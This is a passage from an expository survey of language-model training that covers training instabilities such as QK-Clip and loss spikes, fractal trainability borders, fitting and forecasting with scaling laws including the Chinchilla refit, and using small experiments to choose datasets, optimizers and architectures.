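*Kimi K2* (2025) describes an early warning of this kind during the development of Kimi K2, a language model from China released that year. The team wanted to use Muon, an optimizer that gets more out of each training token than Adam, but in a trial with 53 billion parameters the largest attention scores soon passed 1,000. The usual rescaling remedy didn't fit the model's form of attention, so the team devised QK-Clip, which checks the scores after each training step. Attention runs as many parallel copies, called heads. If a head's largest score S is above 100, QK-Clip multiplies both sets of weights behind the score by √(100/S). For a score of 400, it halves both sets, which brings the score back to 100.

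Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, and the team trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The largest attention scores quickly reached the cap of 100, then fell below it without further intervention after about 30% of the run. Repeating a run this large to test whether a precaution was necessary is impractical, so the evidence for QK-Clip comes mostly from the smaller trial. Other developers have adopted QK-Clip, and *Motif 3* (2026) reports using the same threshold of 100 for its main training run. However, in the experiments of *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025), QK-Clip failed to prevent instability at the highest learning rate.

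Large runs can also become unstable for reasons unrelated to attention scores. In DeepSeek's largest V4 model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, a router sends each token through only a few of the model's many blocks, or "experts". *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) traces its loss spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. Restoring a saved copy of the model helped only until the next spike. Limiting certain signals inside the experts to a fixed range worked, as did rewinding training a short way after a spike and then temporarily choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters. The developers say they can't yet fully explain in theory why either measure works.

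*InfiX-V1* (2026) attributes most of its spikes to extreme values and to rounding, which also caused Boris's trouble in the alchemy talk. The number format the InfiX team used for speed is too coarse to represent 257 exactly. Rounding could make two experts' scores equal and send a token to the wrong expert. The team added limits on extreme values only after spikes had appeared, and the loss eventually fell below that of a run without the limits.

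A spike can also come from the data, and analyzing the optimizer alone could not predict it. *Reactive Optimizers* (2026) describes inserting stretches of random images and labels into CIFAR-10 training. The first two stretches lowered test accuracy by 50 and 66 percentage points, even though an AI agent was adjusting the optimizer during the run. The agent then wrote a rule to hold back any batch whose loss was far above that of recent clean batches.

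### Fractal borders

The border between settings that train and settings that fail can be intricate even at very small scales, which makes it hard to map. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) trained a two-layer network with 16 hidden units and 272 parameters at every point on a fine grid of learning rates, one rate for each layer, and colored the points by whether training converged. When he zoomed in on the border, it stayed intricate over more than ten orders of magnitude in all six versions of the experiment, including one that trained on random samples of the data.

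The best-known fractals come from a similar procedure. To draw the Mandelbrot set, a computer starts at zero and repeatedly squares the current number and adds a constant c. If c is 1, the sequence runs 1, 2, 5, 26 and grows without limit. If c is −1, it alternates between −1 and 0. The border between the values of c that keep the sequence bounded and those that don't is a fractal. Gradient descent also applies one rule repeatedly, and either settles or diverges.

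The practical effect depends on the border's fractal dimension, which is 1 for a smooth curve and approaches 2 for a curve that nearly fills the plane. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), which finds similar borders in small language-model architectures, gives Sohl-Dickstein's range as 1.17 to 1.98. A builder who knows both learning rates only to within some margin of error can't tell whether training will be stable at settings near the border. Halving that margin halves the area of uncertain settings if the border is smooth, but removes only about 27% of it at a dimension of 1.55 and just over 1% at 1.98.

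Close to a fractal border, therefore, no simple formula can predict which settings will work, and even a very precise measurement may not help. This doesn't rule out predictions further away, where small changes in the settings don't change the outcome. Not all of the border is fractal, either. If the first layer's learning rate is close to zero, only the output layer trains, and the bowl formula gives a smooth border. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) shows that adding small ripples to a simple loss can produce a fractal border once they are strong enough to make the loss non-convex, so a fractal border doesn't mean that a network is too complicated to understand.

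A builder can often keep training stable just by choosing settings well away from those that make it unstable, but Sohl-Dickstein points out that the best settings usually lie near the edge of instability. Software that tunes settings automatically also tends to end up near that edge, where a tiny change may turn its best run into a failure.

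## Forecasting the final loss from smaller training runs

Once builders have settings that keep training stable, they next estimate the loss the full run will reach. They can't derive this number from theory for a language model, so they extrapolate it from a "ladder" of small models trained with the same recipe.

### Fitting the ladder

The standard curve comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Their team at DeepMind trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted

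$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, and it is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, after "the coin came up", even a perfect model can only give "heads" and "tails" a probability of one half each, for a loss of 0.69. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is that from limited data and training.

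The ladder has to vary N and D separately. If every model got 20 tokens per parameter, the two terms would shrink together and nobody could tell them apart. A computer then searches for the five constants that bring the curve closest to the measured losses. Hoffmann and colleagues measured the errors with the Huber loss, which keeps a few outlying runs from dominating the fit.

Leaving out E, the loss floor, can make the forecast too low. Suppose three models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, reach losses of 3.0, 2.5 and 2.25. These losses fit a floor of 2 plus an excess that halves at each step, so a model with 1,000 times more compute than the largest should reach 2.03. The best straight line on logarithmic axes, which has no floor, would give 1.44. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) describes the same error in fits to small Pythia models, where a curve with no floor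 put the loss of the 12-billion-parameter model 0.50 too low.

### Splitting a compute budget

The same formula shows how to spend a fixed amount of compute. Training takes about C = 6ND operations, so a larger model leaves room for less data. Substituting D = C/(6N) gives a loss that depends only on N:

$$L = E + A N^{-\alpha} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero. Multiplying that condition by N gives

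$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At the best split, therefore, making the model 1% larger gains exactly as much as giving up 1% of the data loses. Solving for N and D gives

$$N = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

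If α and β are about equal, both powers are close to one half. A builder with 100 times the compute should then make the model about 10 times larger and train it on about 10 times more data.

### A worked forecast

Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to repeat the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 245 of the runs from a published chart by reading the position and color of each dot. After dropping five outliers, they got noticeably different constants. They also found more precise values of the original constants in comments in the source file of Hoffmann and colleagues' paper.

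| Constants | E | A | α | B | β | Forecast for Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as printed | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 1.937 |
| Original, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 1.921 |
| Refit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 1.974 |

With the refitted constants, 70 billion to the power 0.3478 is about 5,915, so the size term is 482.01/5,915 = 0.081. The data term is 2,085.43/27,737 = 0.075. Adding the unrounded terms to the floor of 1.817 gives a predicted loss of 1.974. The original constants, as printed, give a lower floor and a much larger data term of 0.163.

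All three forecasts are within 3% of one another, but even small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute, because most of the loss is a floor that no amount of compute can remove. According to the refit, only 0.157 of Chinchilla's loss is above the floor, and this excess is proportional to compute to the power −0.178 when the builder splits the compute well. Doubling the compute therefore lowers the loss by only 0.018, from 1.974 to 1.956. Lowering it by 0.037, the gap between the forecasts from the printed constants and the refit, would take about 4.5 times the compute. A forecast error of 1% is equivalent to about a doubling of compute, and an error of 0.2% to about 15% more compute.

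The forecasts also diverge at larger scales. For a model trained with 100 times Chinchilla's compute, using each formula's own optimal split between model size and training data, the refit gives a loss of 1.89 and the unrounded original gives 1.80.

Errors in the fit matter less when deciding how to split compute between parameters and training tokens, because the loss changes little near the best split. For Chinchilla's budget, the refit recommends 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, very close to what the team used. The unrounded original fit recommends about 41 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, but according to the refit, this would raise the loss by only 0.003. Halving Chinchilla's size and doubling its data would raise the forecast loss by about 0.005, and the smaller model would take half as much compute to run. The formula for the best split counts only training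 compute, so a developer who expects heavy use has good reason to train a smaller model for longer.

### Forecasts made in advance

OpenAI made the first well-known advance forecast, for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a curve with a floor to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run started, without using any partial results, and reported that it was highly accurate. Outsiders could not check the claim because OpenAI published neither the model's size nor its compute.

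Marin's Delphi forecast, which was within 0.2% at 300 times the compute, covers a smaller gap in scale, but anyone can inspect it. The 6.7-billion-parameter Delphi model described earlier came from the top of the ladder. It was trained on only about one token per parameter because a ladder needs models that are too large or too small for their compute budgets, to show where the best size lies between them. For the same compute, the refitted Chinchilla constants imply a best size of about 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 33 billion tokens. Marin's *About Delphi* puts the final run at 628 billion tokens, or about 25 per parameter.

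In spring 2026 Marin registered a second forecast, for a model with 129 billion parameters that uses only 16 billion of them on each token. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team forecast a loss of 2.252 and the finished run's loss was lower. A loss below the forecast is still a forecasting error, and a builder deciding whether a run is worth its cost needs errors to be small in both directions.

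The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) applies it to models of particle collisions, trained on a billion "jets", the sprays of particles that collisions produce. The researchers fitted the curve to 136 combinations of model size and compute, none using more than 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. They then trained five more models, and the forecasts were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at worst.

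These forecasts succeeded, but people are more likely to publish a forecast that worked. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) says the promise of predictable performance at large scale "proved difficult to keep", and cites a literature survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce and those from small models unreliable. The best forecasts came from teams that tightly controlled one recipe and trained the large model themselves, so they are weak evidence of how well a builder can do with a formula from somebody else's paper.

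### Why two teams gave opposite advice

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the paper that made scaling laws for language models widely known. They concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.27. Under their rule, a builder with 100 times the compute would make the model 29 times as large but use only 3.5 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 10.

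DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters. By the 2022 estimate, a model of that size should be trained with 17 times as much compute as Gopher was. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data, and it predicted text better on every part of the Pile, a large test collection. By the refitted formula, Gopher would have needed nearly twice as much compute to match Chinchilla.

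Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan's team had used one schedule length for every model and took losses from partway through training as estimates for shorter runs. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were worse than if the schedule had been set to end there. This made short runs look less effective than they were and larger models look better.

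The explanation is plausible, but it turned out not to be the main one. Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result on two datasets and then removed its causes one at a time. They found three:

- Kaplan's team left out the computation in the last layer, which is a large share of the total in a small model.
- The warmup was too long for small models with short runs.
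- The optimizer's settings needed tuning for each size.

With these corrected, the results agreed closely with Chinchilla's, even without careful decay of the learning rate.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the gap to Kaplan's team leaving the embedding out of its parameter counts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a small model with 8 layers, each 512 units wide, has about 25 million parameters in its layers and another 26 million in its embedding. A large model with 80 layers, each 8,192 units wide, has 64 billion in its layers and only 0.4 billion in its embedding. The large model is therefore about 1,280 times the size of the small one if the embedding is counted, and about 2,560 times if it isn't. As a result, a rule for how model size should grow is steeper when fitted to these two models without their embeddings. The distortion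 shrinks as models get larger, but most of Kaplan's models were small.

Each team's curve fit its own data well, and neither team had made an arithmetic error that a reader could have spotted. The curves differed because the teams counted different things and did not train their small models equally well. A badly tuned small model has a higher loss than it should, which changes the slope of the fitted line.

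### Fitting choices that change the answer

The fit can go wrong even when the training runs are perfect. Hoffmann and colleagues used 20 tokens per parameter for Chinchilla, but the constants they published imply a ratio of about 70, according to Besiroglu and colleagues, who found two causes of the discrepancy. First, the constants were rounded. Writing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the data term by 13% at 100 billion tokens. Second, the fitting program stopped too early because Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the values small enough to trigger the program's stopping rule. A lead author of the Chinchilla paper confirmed this.

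The early stop also made one of the paper's exponents look more precisely estimated than it was. The paper gave it a range of 0.454 to 0.455, but Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that a range that narrow would require over 600,000 training runs. The range was narrow because the program hardly moved from its starting point each time it repeated the fit on a different sample of the data.

The other methods in the 2022 paper were not affected. One of them trains models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets, plots loss against size, fits a parabola to each budget's curve and takes the lowest point as the best size. This avoids the five-constant formula, but a parabola is symmetric, and the loss curve is symmetric (on a logarithmic scale) only if α equals β. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) examines the resulting biases, and those from testing sizes that are not centered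 on the curve's lowest point. If the sizes drift off center as budgets grow, the error grows too and carries over into the builder's extrapolation.

Builders must also choose the shape of the formula. In the standard one, doubling the data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) proposed a more flexible surface called Farseer and reported a much better fit. *Skaling* (2026) tests another formula, which links the terms for model size and data. On the Farseer runs, its error in extrapolating to larger models was two thirds lower than the standard formula's, but in the most distant test it was only about 6% better. When the fit used an L-shaped selection of the runs, its error in that test was about a sixth of the standard formula's. The choice of shape thus seems to matter most when a builder has few runs to fit. *Beyond the Log-Linear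 Frontier* compares a power-law formula with a curved surface on the Chinchilla data. When fitted to the models with up to 4 billion parameters, the power law predicted the losses of 24 larger models with an average error of 1.34%, compared with 0.79% for the curved surface.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty about the exponent matters most when extrapolating far beyond the pilot runs. If the exponent is off by 0.02, the forecast of the excess loss is off by a factor of 300^0.02, or 12%, at 300 times the compute, and by 20% at 10,000 times. For an excess like Chinchilla's, 12% is about 0.019, or 1% of the total loss. The same work recommends holding back some of the larger pilot runs to test the curve before relying on it. This takes little extra compute and catches a bend in the curve that starts within the range of the pilot runs, but not one that starts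 above it.

Despite these faults, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the main advice holds up when the original analysis is perturbed in various ways. This fits with how little the loss changes near the best model size. A builder can get the constants somewhat wrong and still choose a good size, but the same mistake can spoil a forecast of the loss.

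### Why the loss follows a power law

Under a power law, each doubling of an input, such as data, shrinks its term in the loss by the same fraction. In the refit, doubling the data cuts the data term by 22%, whether from 1 to 2 billion tokens or from 1 to 2 trillion. If theorists could explain why the loss follows a power law, they might be able to calculate the exponents without a series of smaller training runs.

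One family of explanations starts from the geometry of the data. Suppose the inputs lie on a surface with d dimensions, and the model predicts each new point from the nearest examples. Halving the distance between neighbors takes 4 times as many examples when d is 2, as on a flat sheet, and 1,024 times as many when d is 10. If the error is proportional to the distance, it falls as the number of examples to the power −1/d. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, sets out a related account in steps. This account starts from how much the data vary in each direction. If the variation falls off as a power law from the strongest direction to the weakest, larger models and datasets capture ever weaker directions, and the loss also follows a power law. This account is close to the kernel theory described earlier and has the same weakness, since language models learn their own features.

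*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) summarizes another explanation, from Eric Michaud, in which predicting text requires a huge number of separate skills, or "quanta", that a model either has or lacks. Suppose the k-th most common skill appears with frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+q), and a model learns the common ones first. Once the model has learned n skills, the loss from the rest is roughly proportional to 1/n^q. If the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its parameters, the exponent for model size is q. With limited data, a skill must also appear often enough to be learnable. In a dataset of size D, the k-th skill appears about D/k^(1+q) times, so n grows only as D^(1/(1+q)), and the exponent for data is q/(1+q).

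So the data exponent should be smaller than the size exponent. With the refitted size exponent, q = 0.348, the data exponent should be 0.258, but the refit gives 0.366. This is evidence against the simplest version of the idea, but it is not decisive, because the derivation is for models that train repeatedly on a limited dataset, and Chinchilla's training runs were not designed to test that.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, reject the premise that the data determine the exponents. They start from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference, whatever the features are. Liu and Gore also argue that layers average out one another's errors, which makes the depth-dependent part of the loss proportional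 to 1/depth. The last step of a language model, which turns scores into probabilities, slows training in a way that gives an exponent of 1/3 for training time, and so roughly for data. The number of parameters grows as width squared times depth, so at the best ratio of width to depth, the width and depth terms combine to give an exponent of 1/3 for model size as well.

These numbers are close to the refitted 0.348 and 0.366, whose standard errors are about 0.02. Liu and Gore also fitted the Chinchilla, Pythia and Farseer models with the exponents fixed at their theoretical values, and the fits were good. This is respectable but limited evidence, because they left out some briefly trained Chinchilla runs that did not follow the law, and because a fit with free coefficients can look good even when an exponent is modestly wrong. They present universality as a hypothesis that needs more verification.

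### Deriving an exponent from text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to calculate an exponent beforehand. It considers a model large enough, and trained for long enough, that only the amount of data limits its performance. In its account, more data mainly helps the model use words further back in the text.

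The first of the argument's two ingredients is how quickly the connection between two tokens fades with distance. Cagnetta and colleagues compared how often each pair of tokens occurs n places apart with how often it would by chance, and found that the connection weakens roughly as 1/n^ρ. Estimates of its strength from a dataset of P tokens have random noise of about 1/√P. A connection is detectable only if it is stronger than this noise, so the furthest distance at which one can be detected grows as P^(1/(2ρ)).

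The other ingredient is how much the extra context helps. Even an ideal predictor that sees the previous n tokens has some loss, and as n grows, this loss approaches its floor as 1/n^γ. Putting the furthest usable distance in place of n gives

$$L(P) - L_{\infty} \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\rho)}$$

The team measured both quantities on TinyStories, a set of short children's stories written by AI, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles.

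| Dataset | γ (value of context) | ρ (fading of connections) | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, ten times as much data should extend the usable context by a factor of 3.7 and remove 35% of the excess loss. On WikiText, it should remove 28% of the excess loss.

Cagnetta and colleagues then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers from scratch on different amounts of each dataset, and the losses fell at about the predicted rates. The measured exponent agreed with the prediction, within the errors, over up to 10 of the first 12 points on TinyStories and all 8 on WikiText. A stricter test used the loss at each context length separately. These curves look quite different, but rescaling them by the measured γ and ρ, with no free parameter to adjust, brought them nearly onto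 a single curve.

This is the best prediction so far of an exponent for a language model on natural text, but it falls short of what a builder needs. To find γ, the team had to train a language model on the largest dataset and measure its loss at each context length, because nobody can estimate the ideal loss by counting long passages that occur only once. The exponent also gives only the steepness of the curve, and calculating a loss requires the floor and the coefficient too. The usable context in the experiments reached a few tens of tokens, while current models read over 100,000. On WikiText, the connections fade at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens. The theory also assumes that the model quickly learns to use whatever context is within reach. Measurements at short distances supported this assumption, but the team expects it to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods.

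Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, derive how loss depends on model width. Their model has fixed random embeddings and predicts each token only from the one before it. The scaling exponent follows from how steeply word frequencies fall from common words to rare ones. The predicted curves closely match experiments on WikiText2 and OpenWebText, but the model is far simpler than a transformer.

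Cagnetta's theory and Liu and Gore's seem to conflict. Cagnetta's gives different exponents for different texts, both well below 1/3, while Liu and Gore's gives 1/3 for nearly any text. The theories may describe different situations, since Cagnetta's models had limited data and ample training, while Liu and Gore's theory covers models that see mostly fresh text and are limited by the number of training steps. Researchers could test the two theories against each other by training large models for a single pass on two kinds of text with clearly different values of γ/(2ρ) and checking whether the exponents differ. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, says that fitted exponents appear to depend more on the data than on details of the architecture, which favors Cagnetta's theory. It also says that no rigorous theory of scaling laws yet covers transformers or attention.

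Simon and colleagues also count Cagnetta's result as progress, but no method yet predicts the exponents reliably across realistic settings. Even with a theory that did, the builder would still have to measure the floor and the coefficients on small models. The theory would be valuable anyway, because knowing the exponents would remove the error that grows fastest as the forecast extends further beyond those models.

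## Choosing between two designs with small experiments

Often a builder only needs to know which of two datasets, optimizers or architectures will give a large model the lower loss. This should be easier than forecasting the loss itself, because an error that affects both candidates equally leaves their order unchanged. But the differences are small. According to the refitted Chinchilla formula, a method that helps as much as 1.4 times the compute would lower Chinchilla's loss by only about 0.009, or less than half a percent. The order can also change with size, so the candidate that does better in small experiments may not be the better one for a large model.

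### How a ranking reverses

Suppose the losses of two designs depend on training compute C, counted in multiples of one small test run:

$$L_A = 2 + 1.0\,C^{-0.10}, \qquad L_B = 2 + 1.2\,C^{-0.15}$$

| Compute | Loss of A | Loss of B | Speedup of B over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.200 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 2.794 | 2.850 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 2.631 | 2.601 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.501 | 2.426 | 5.1 |

The speedup is the compute A would need to match B's loss, divided by the compute B used. The loss curves cross where C to the power 0.05 is 1.2, so C = 1.2²⁰, or about 38. A builder who tested both designs at C = 1 and C = 10 would find A better both times and would choose the wrong design for any run above about C = 38. The crossing point is also hard to estimate, because changing B's exponent from 0.15 to 0.14 moves it from 38 to 95.

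If the two designs had the same exponent and the same floor, the speedup would be the same at every size and the ranking would never reverse. So it matters a lot whether real designs differ in their exponents or only in the number in front.

### Datasets

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained 1,050 language models to find out how well researchers can choose training data using small runs. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets, mostly web text filtered and mixed in different ways. They trained each combination from three random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data. They then used the smaller models to predict which of two datasets would give the 1-billion-parameter model a higher average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

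Simply ranking the 25 datasets by the scores of 150-million-parameter models gave the right choice for about 80% of the pairs, or about 240 of 300, where guessing would get 150. Training a model of that size takes about 2% of the compute needed for a 1-billion-parameter model, so a builder could test all 25 datasets with about half the compute of one large run.

The team also tried eight ways of fitting curves to results from models of several sizes and extrapolating them. None led to better decisions than ranking the datasets at a single size with the same compute. This is surprising, since a comparison at one size can't show whether two curves will cross at a larger one. Magnusson and colleagues infer that reversals are fairly rare among these datasets. But the trends they observed often crossed, and they could not easily tell real crossings from noise.

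On most benchmarks, the standard deviation between seeds reached 2 percentage points for some datasets, even at 1 billion parameters. If two datasets truly differ by 1 point and the standard deviation is 2, comparing one run of each picks the wrong dataset 36% of the time. Averaging three runs of each only lowers that to 27%. Extrapolating a curve magnifies the noise, which may be why the fits did no better.

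Small models fail so often on two code-writing benchmarks that their accuracy is almost useless for telling which dataset is better. Ranking the datasets by a finer measure, the probability that small models gave to the correct answers, led to the right choice about 80% of the time. This measure did not help on two mathematics benchmarks.

Magnusson and colleagues trained all models of a given size with the same settings, but in practice developers tune a large model's settings to the dataset they have chosen. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) showed that changing the settings can change which dataset looks better. It compared a popular web dataset with a version that had more of the repeated text removed. On a model with 125 million parameters, the original did better at one learning rate, and the version with less repetition did better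 at a slightly higher one.

A single training step shows how this can happen. With a learning rate of η, the loss on new text falls by about

$$\eta g - \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 h$$

Here g measures how closely the direction that lowers the loss on the training data matches the direction that lowers it on the new text. h measures how sharply the loss curves along the step. Suppose dataset A has g = 3 and h = 4, and dataset B has g = 2 and h = 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, A lowers the loss by 0.28 and B by 0.195. At a learning rate of 1, A lowers it by 1 and B by 1.5.

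Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models at a tiny learning rate, 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that only the first term matters. They tested this on 23 datasets by comparing the small models' ranking of the datasets with the ranking from larger models tuned separately for each one. The rank correlation (1 if the order is identical, about 0 if unrelated) rose from below 0.75 to above 0.92. At the usual learning rate, a builder who tried only the small model's top few choices could end up with a loss more than 0.25 higher than with the best dataset.

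The one-step formula explains why rankings flip, but it doesn't show that the tiny learning rate gives the right ranking. In the example, the tiny rate favors A, even though B lowers the loss more when each dataset has its own best learning rate (by 2, compared with 1.125 for A). Wang and colleagues prove that the ranking is right only for wide models with fixed random features, which are lazy in the sense described earlier. For real language models, the evidence comes from their experiments, which included more than 20,000 training runs. The largest model, though, had only 1 billion parameters, roughly ten times the size of the small ones.

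### Optimizers

Most language-model developers have used AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step. Several newer optimizers supposedly reach the same loss with half the training. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) checked such claims in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* by tuning AdamW and ten rivals with equal care.

Much of the advertised gain came from comparing against a badly tuned AdamW. Many earlier comparisons had copied their settings from GPT-3. On a 100-million-parameter model, changing the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast as with those settings. A rival no better than AdamW, but with a well-chosen learning rate, would therefore have looked up to twice as fast. Giving every optimizer the same settings doesn't solve the problem, because the best settings differ between optimizers. The Lion optimizer,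 for example, works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW prefers about 0.1.

For each optimizer, the team changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no change did. They then fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at each model size and used it to estimate how much data AdamW would need to match each other optimizer. If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens to match the loss another optimizer reaches with 10 billion, that optimizer's speedup is 1.4.

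The best optimizers, including Muon and Soap, rescale a layer's whole table of weights together, whereas AdamW treats each weight separately. Their speedup over AdamW was at most 1.4 times for models with about 100 million parameters and fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At that size, their lower loss no longer improved benchmark scores, which averaged 67.15% for AdamW and 66.98% for Muon. The fitted curves put Muon slightly behind AdamW when extrapolated to 7 billion parameters.

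The ranking also depended on the amount of data. Muon was the best choice at up to four times the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, but Soap and another optimizer, Kron, overtook it at eight times. It even changed within a run, because the loss curves of different optimizers can cross as the learning rate falls toward the end. Wen and colleagues therefore advise comparing only finished runs. (Magnusson and colleagues found unfinished runs just as useful as finished ones of equal compute, but all of their models used the same training method.)

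In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue instead that the speedup shrank because the larger models had the wrong settings. They worked out how the μP rules for width apply to each optimizer. For example, Muon's learning rate in the hidden layers should stay the same at every width, unlike AdamW's. Muon, Soap and a third optimizer, Shampoo, all kept a speedup of about 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when the team used these rules and had weight decay shrink the weights by a smaller fraction per step in wider models. Muon's speedup at the largest size fell below 1.1 when they scaled its settings by the rules that suit AdamW.

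This makes the steepest part of the decline doubtful. Wen and colleagues tuned directly at sizes up to 520 million parameters, where the speedup fell only to about 1.3. For 1.2 billion they used settings from a fitted formula, which they checked against a full search only for AdamW. If the formula suited Muon less well than AdamW, Muon would have looked worse than it is. Qiu and colleagues checked on their larger models that doubling or halving the learning rate or the weight decay gave no improvement for any of the four optimizers, but they used smaller batches, so the two studies are not strictly comparable. Kimi K2 shows that a form of Muon can train a trillion-parameter model, but nobody has trained the same model with AdamW for comparison.

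### Architectures and gains that grow

Some improvements do the opposite and look better as models grow. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated from published results that better methods had reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, and found little sign that the scaling exponents had changed. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce those gains by experiment and found only a small part of them in small models.

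They removed innovations one at a time from a small transformer. Most turned out to be worth a factor of less than two. The gains also overlapped, so that all the changes since the LSTM together were worth a factor of 7.9, when multiplying the separate results would give 21.7. (The LSTM was a leading design for language before the transformer. It reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary.)

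The team then compared the designs at several sizes. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a loss of 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. The fitted curves imply a factor of about 77 at the compute budgets of 2017. The transformer therefore has a better exponent, like design B in the example. But a modern transformer and one without most of the improvements made since 2017 had nearly the same exponent, so those improvements reduced the compute needed by about the same factor at each size.

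The gains come to a factor of 3,360 when extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023. Two changes whose value grows with compute account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale: the move to transformers and the switch from Kaplan's way of splitting compute to Chinchilla's. These are very long extrapolations, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have seldom tuned LSTMs at scale and that better settings might narrow the gap with transformers. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the team varied the difference in exponents by 25% either way.

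If this is right, a laboratory that tests every idea on small models and keeps only those that do well there may discard its best ideas. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might even hurt performance in small models and improve it in large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts their finding but suggests that causation may partly run the other way, since developers expected to have more compute each year and so may have looked for methods that would benefit from it.

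### Why small models are informative at all

A small model can stand in for a large one, possibly because networks trained on the same data end up alike. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) provides the evidence for the earlier example of image generators that turn the same noise into nearly the same picture. These generators are diffusion models, which remove the noise in steps. Of seven kinds trained on CIFAR-10, even the two least similar produced closely matching images 70% of the time. Models trained on very little data agreed because they had memorized the same images, but with enough data they also agreed on new ones.

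GANs and VAEs, two other kinds of image generator, did not show this agreement. When the task was to fill in the missing part of an image, diffusion models matched well only if they had the same type of architecture.

If the data largely determine what a network learns, a dataset that is good for one network should be good for another, which is consistent with the 80% success rate in DataDecide. But two networks can need very different amounts of training to reach the same result, and a builder comparing optimizers or architectures wants to know that difference.

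*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) makes the broader claim mentioned earlier, that the internal representations of language and vision models become more alike as the models improve. One test uses 1,024 captioned images. For each image, it finds the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly. It does the same for the captions with a language model, then counts how many of the ten match. About 1% would match by chance if the two models were unrelated. The overlap is greater for more capable language models.

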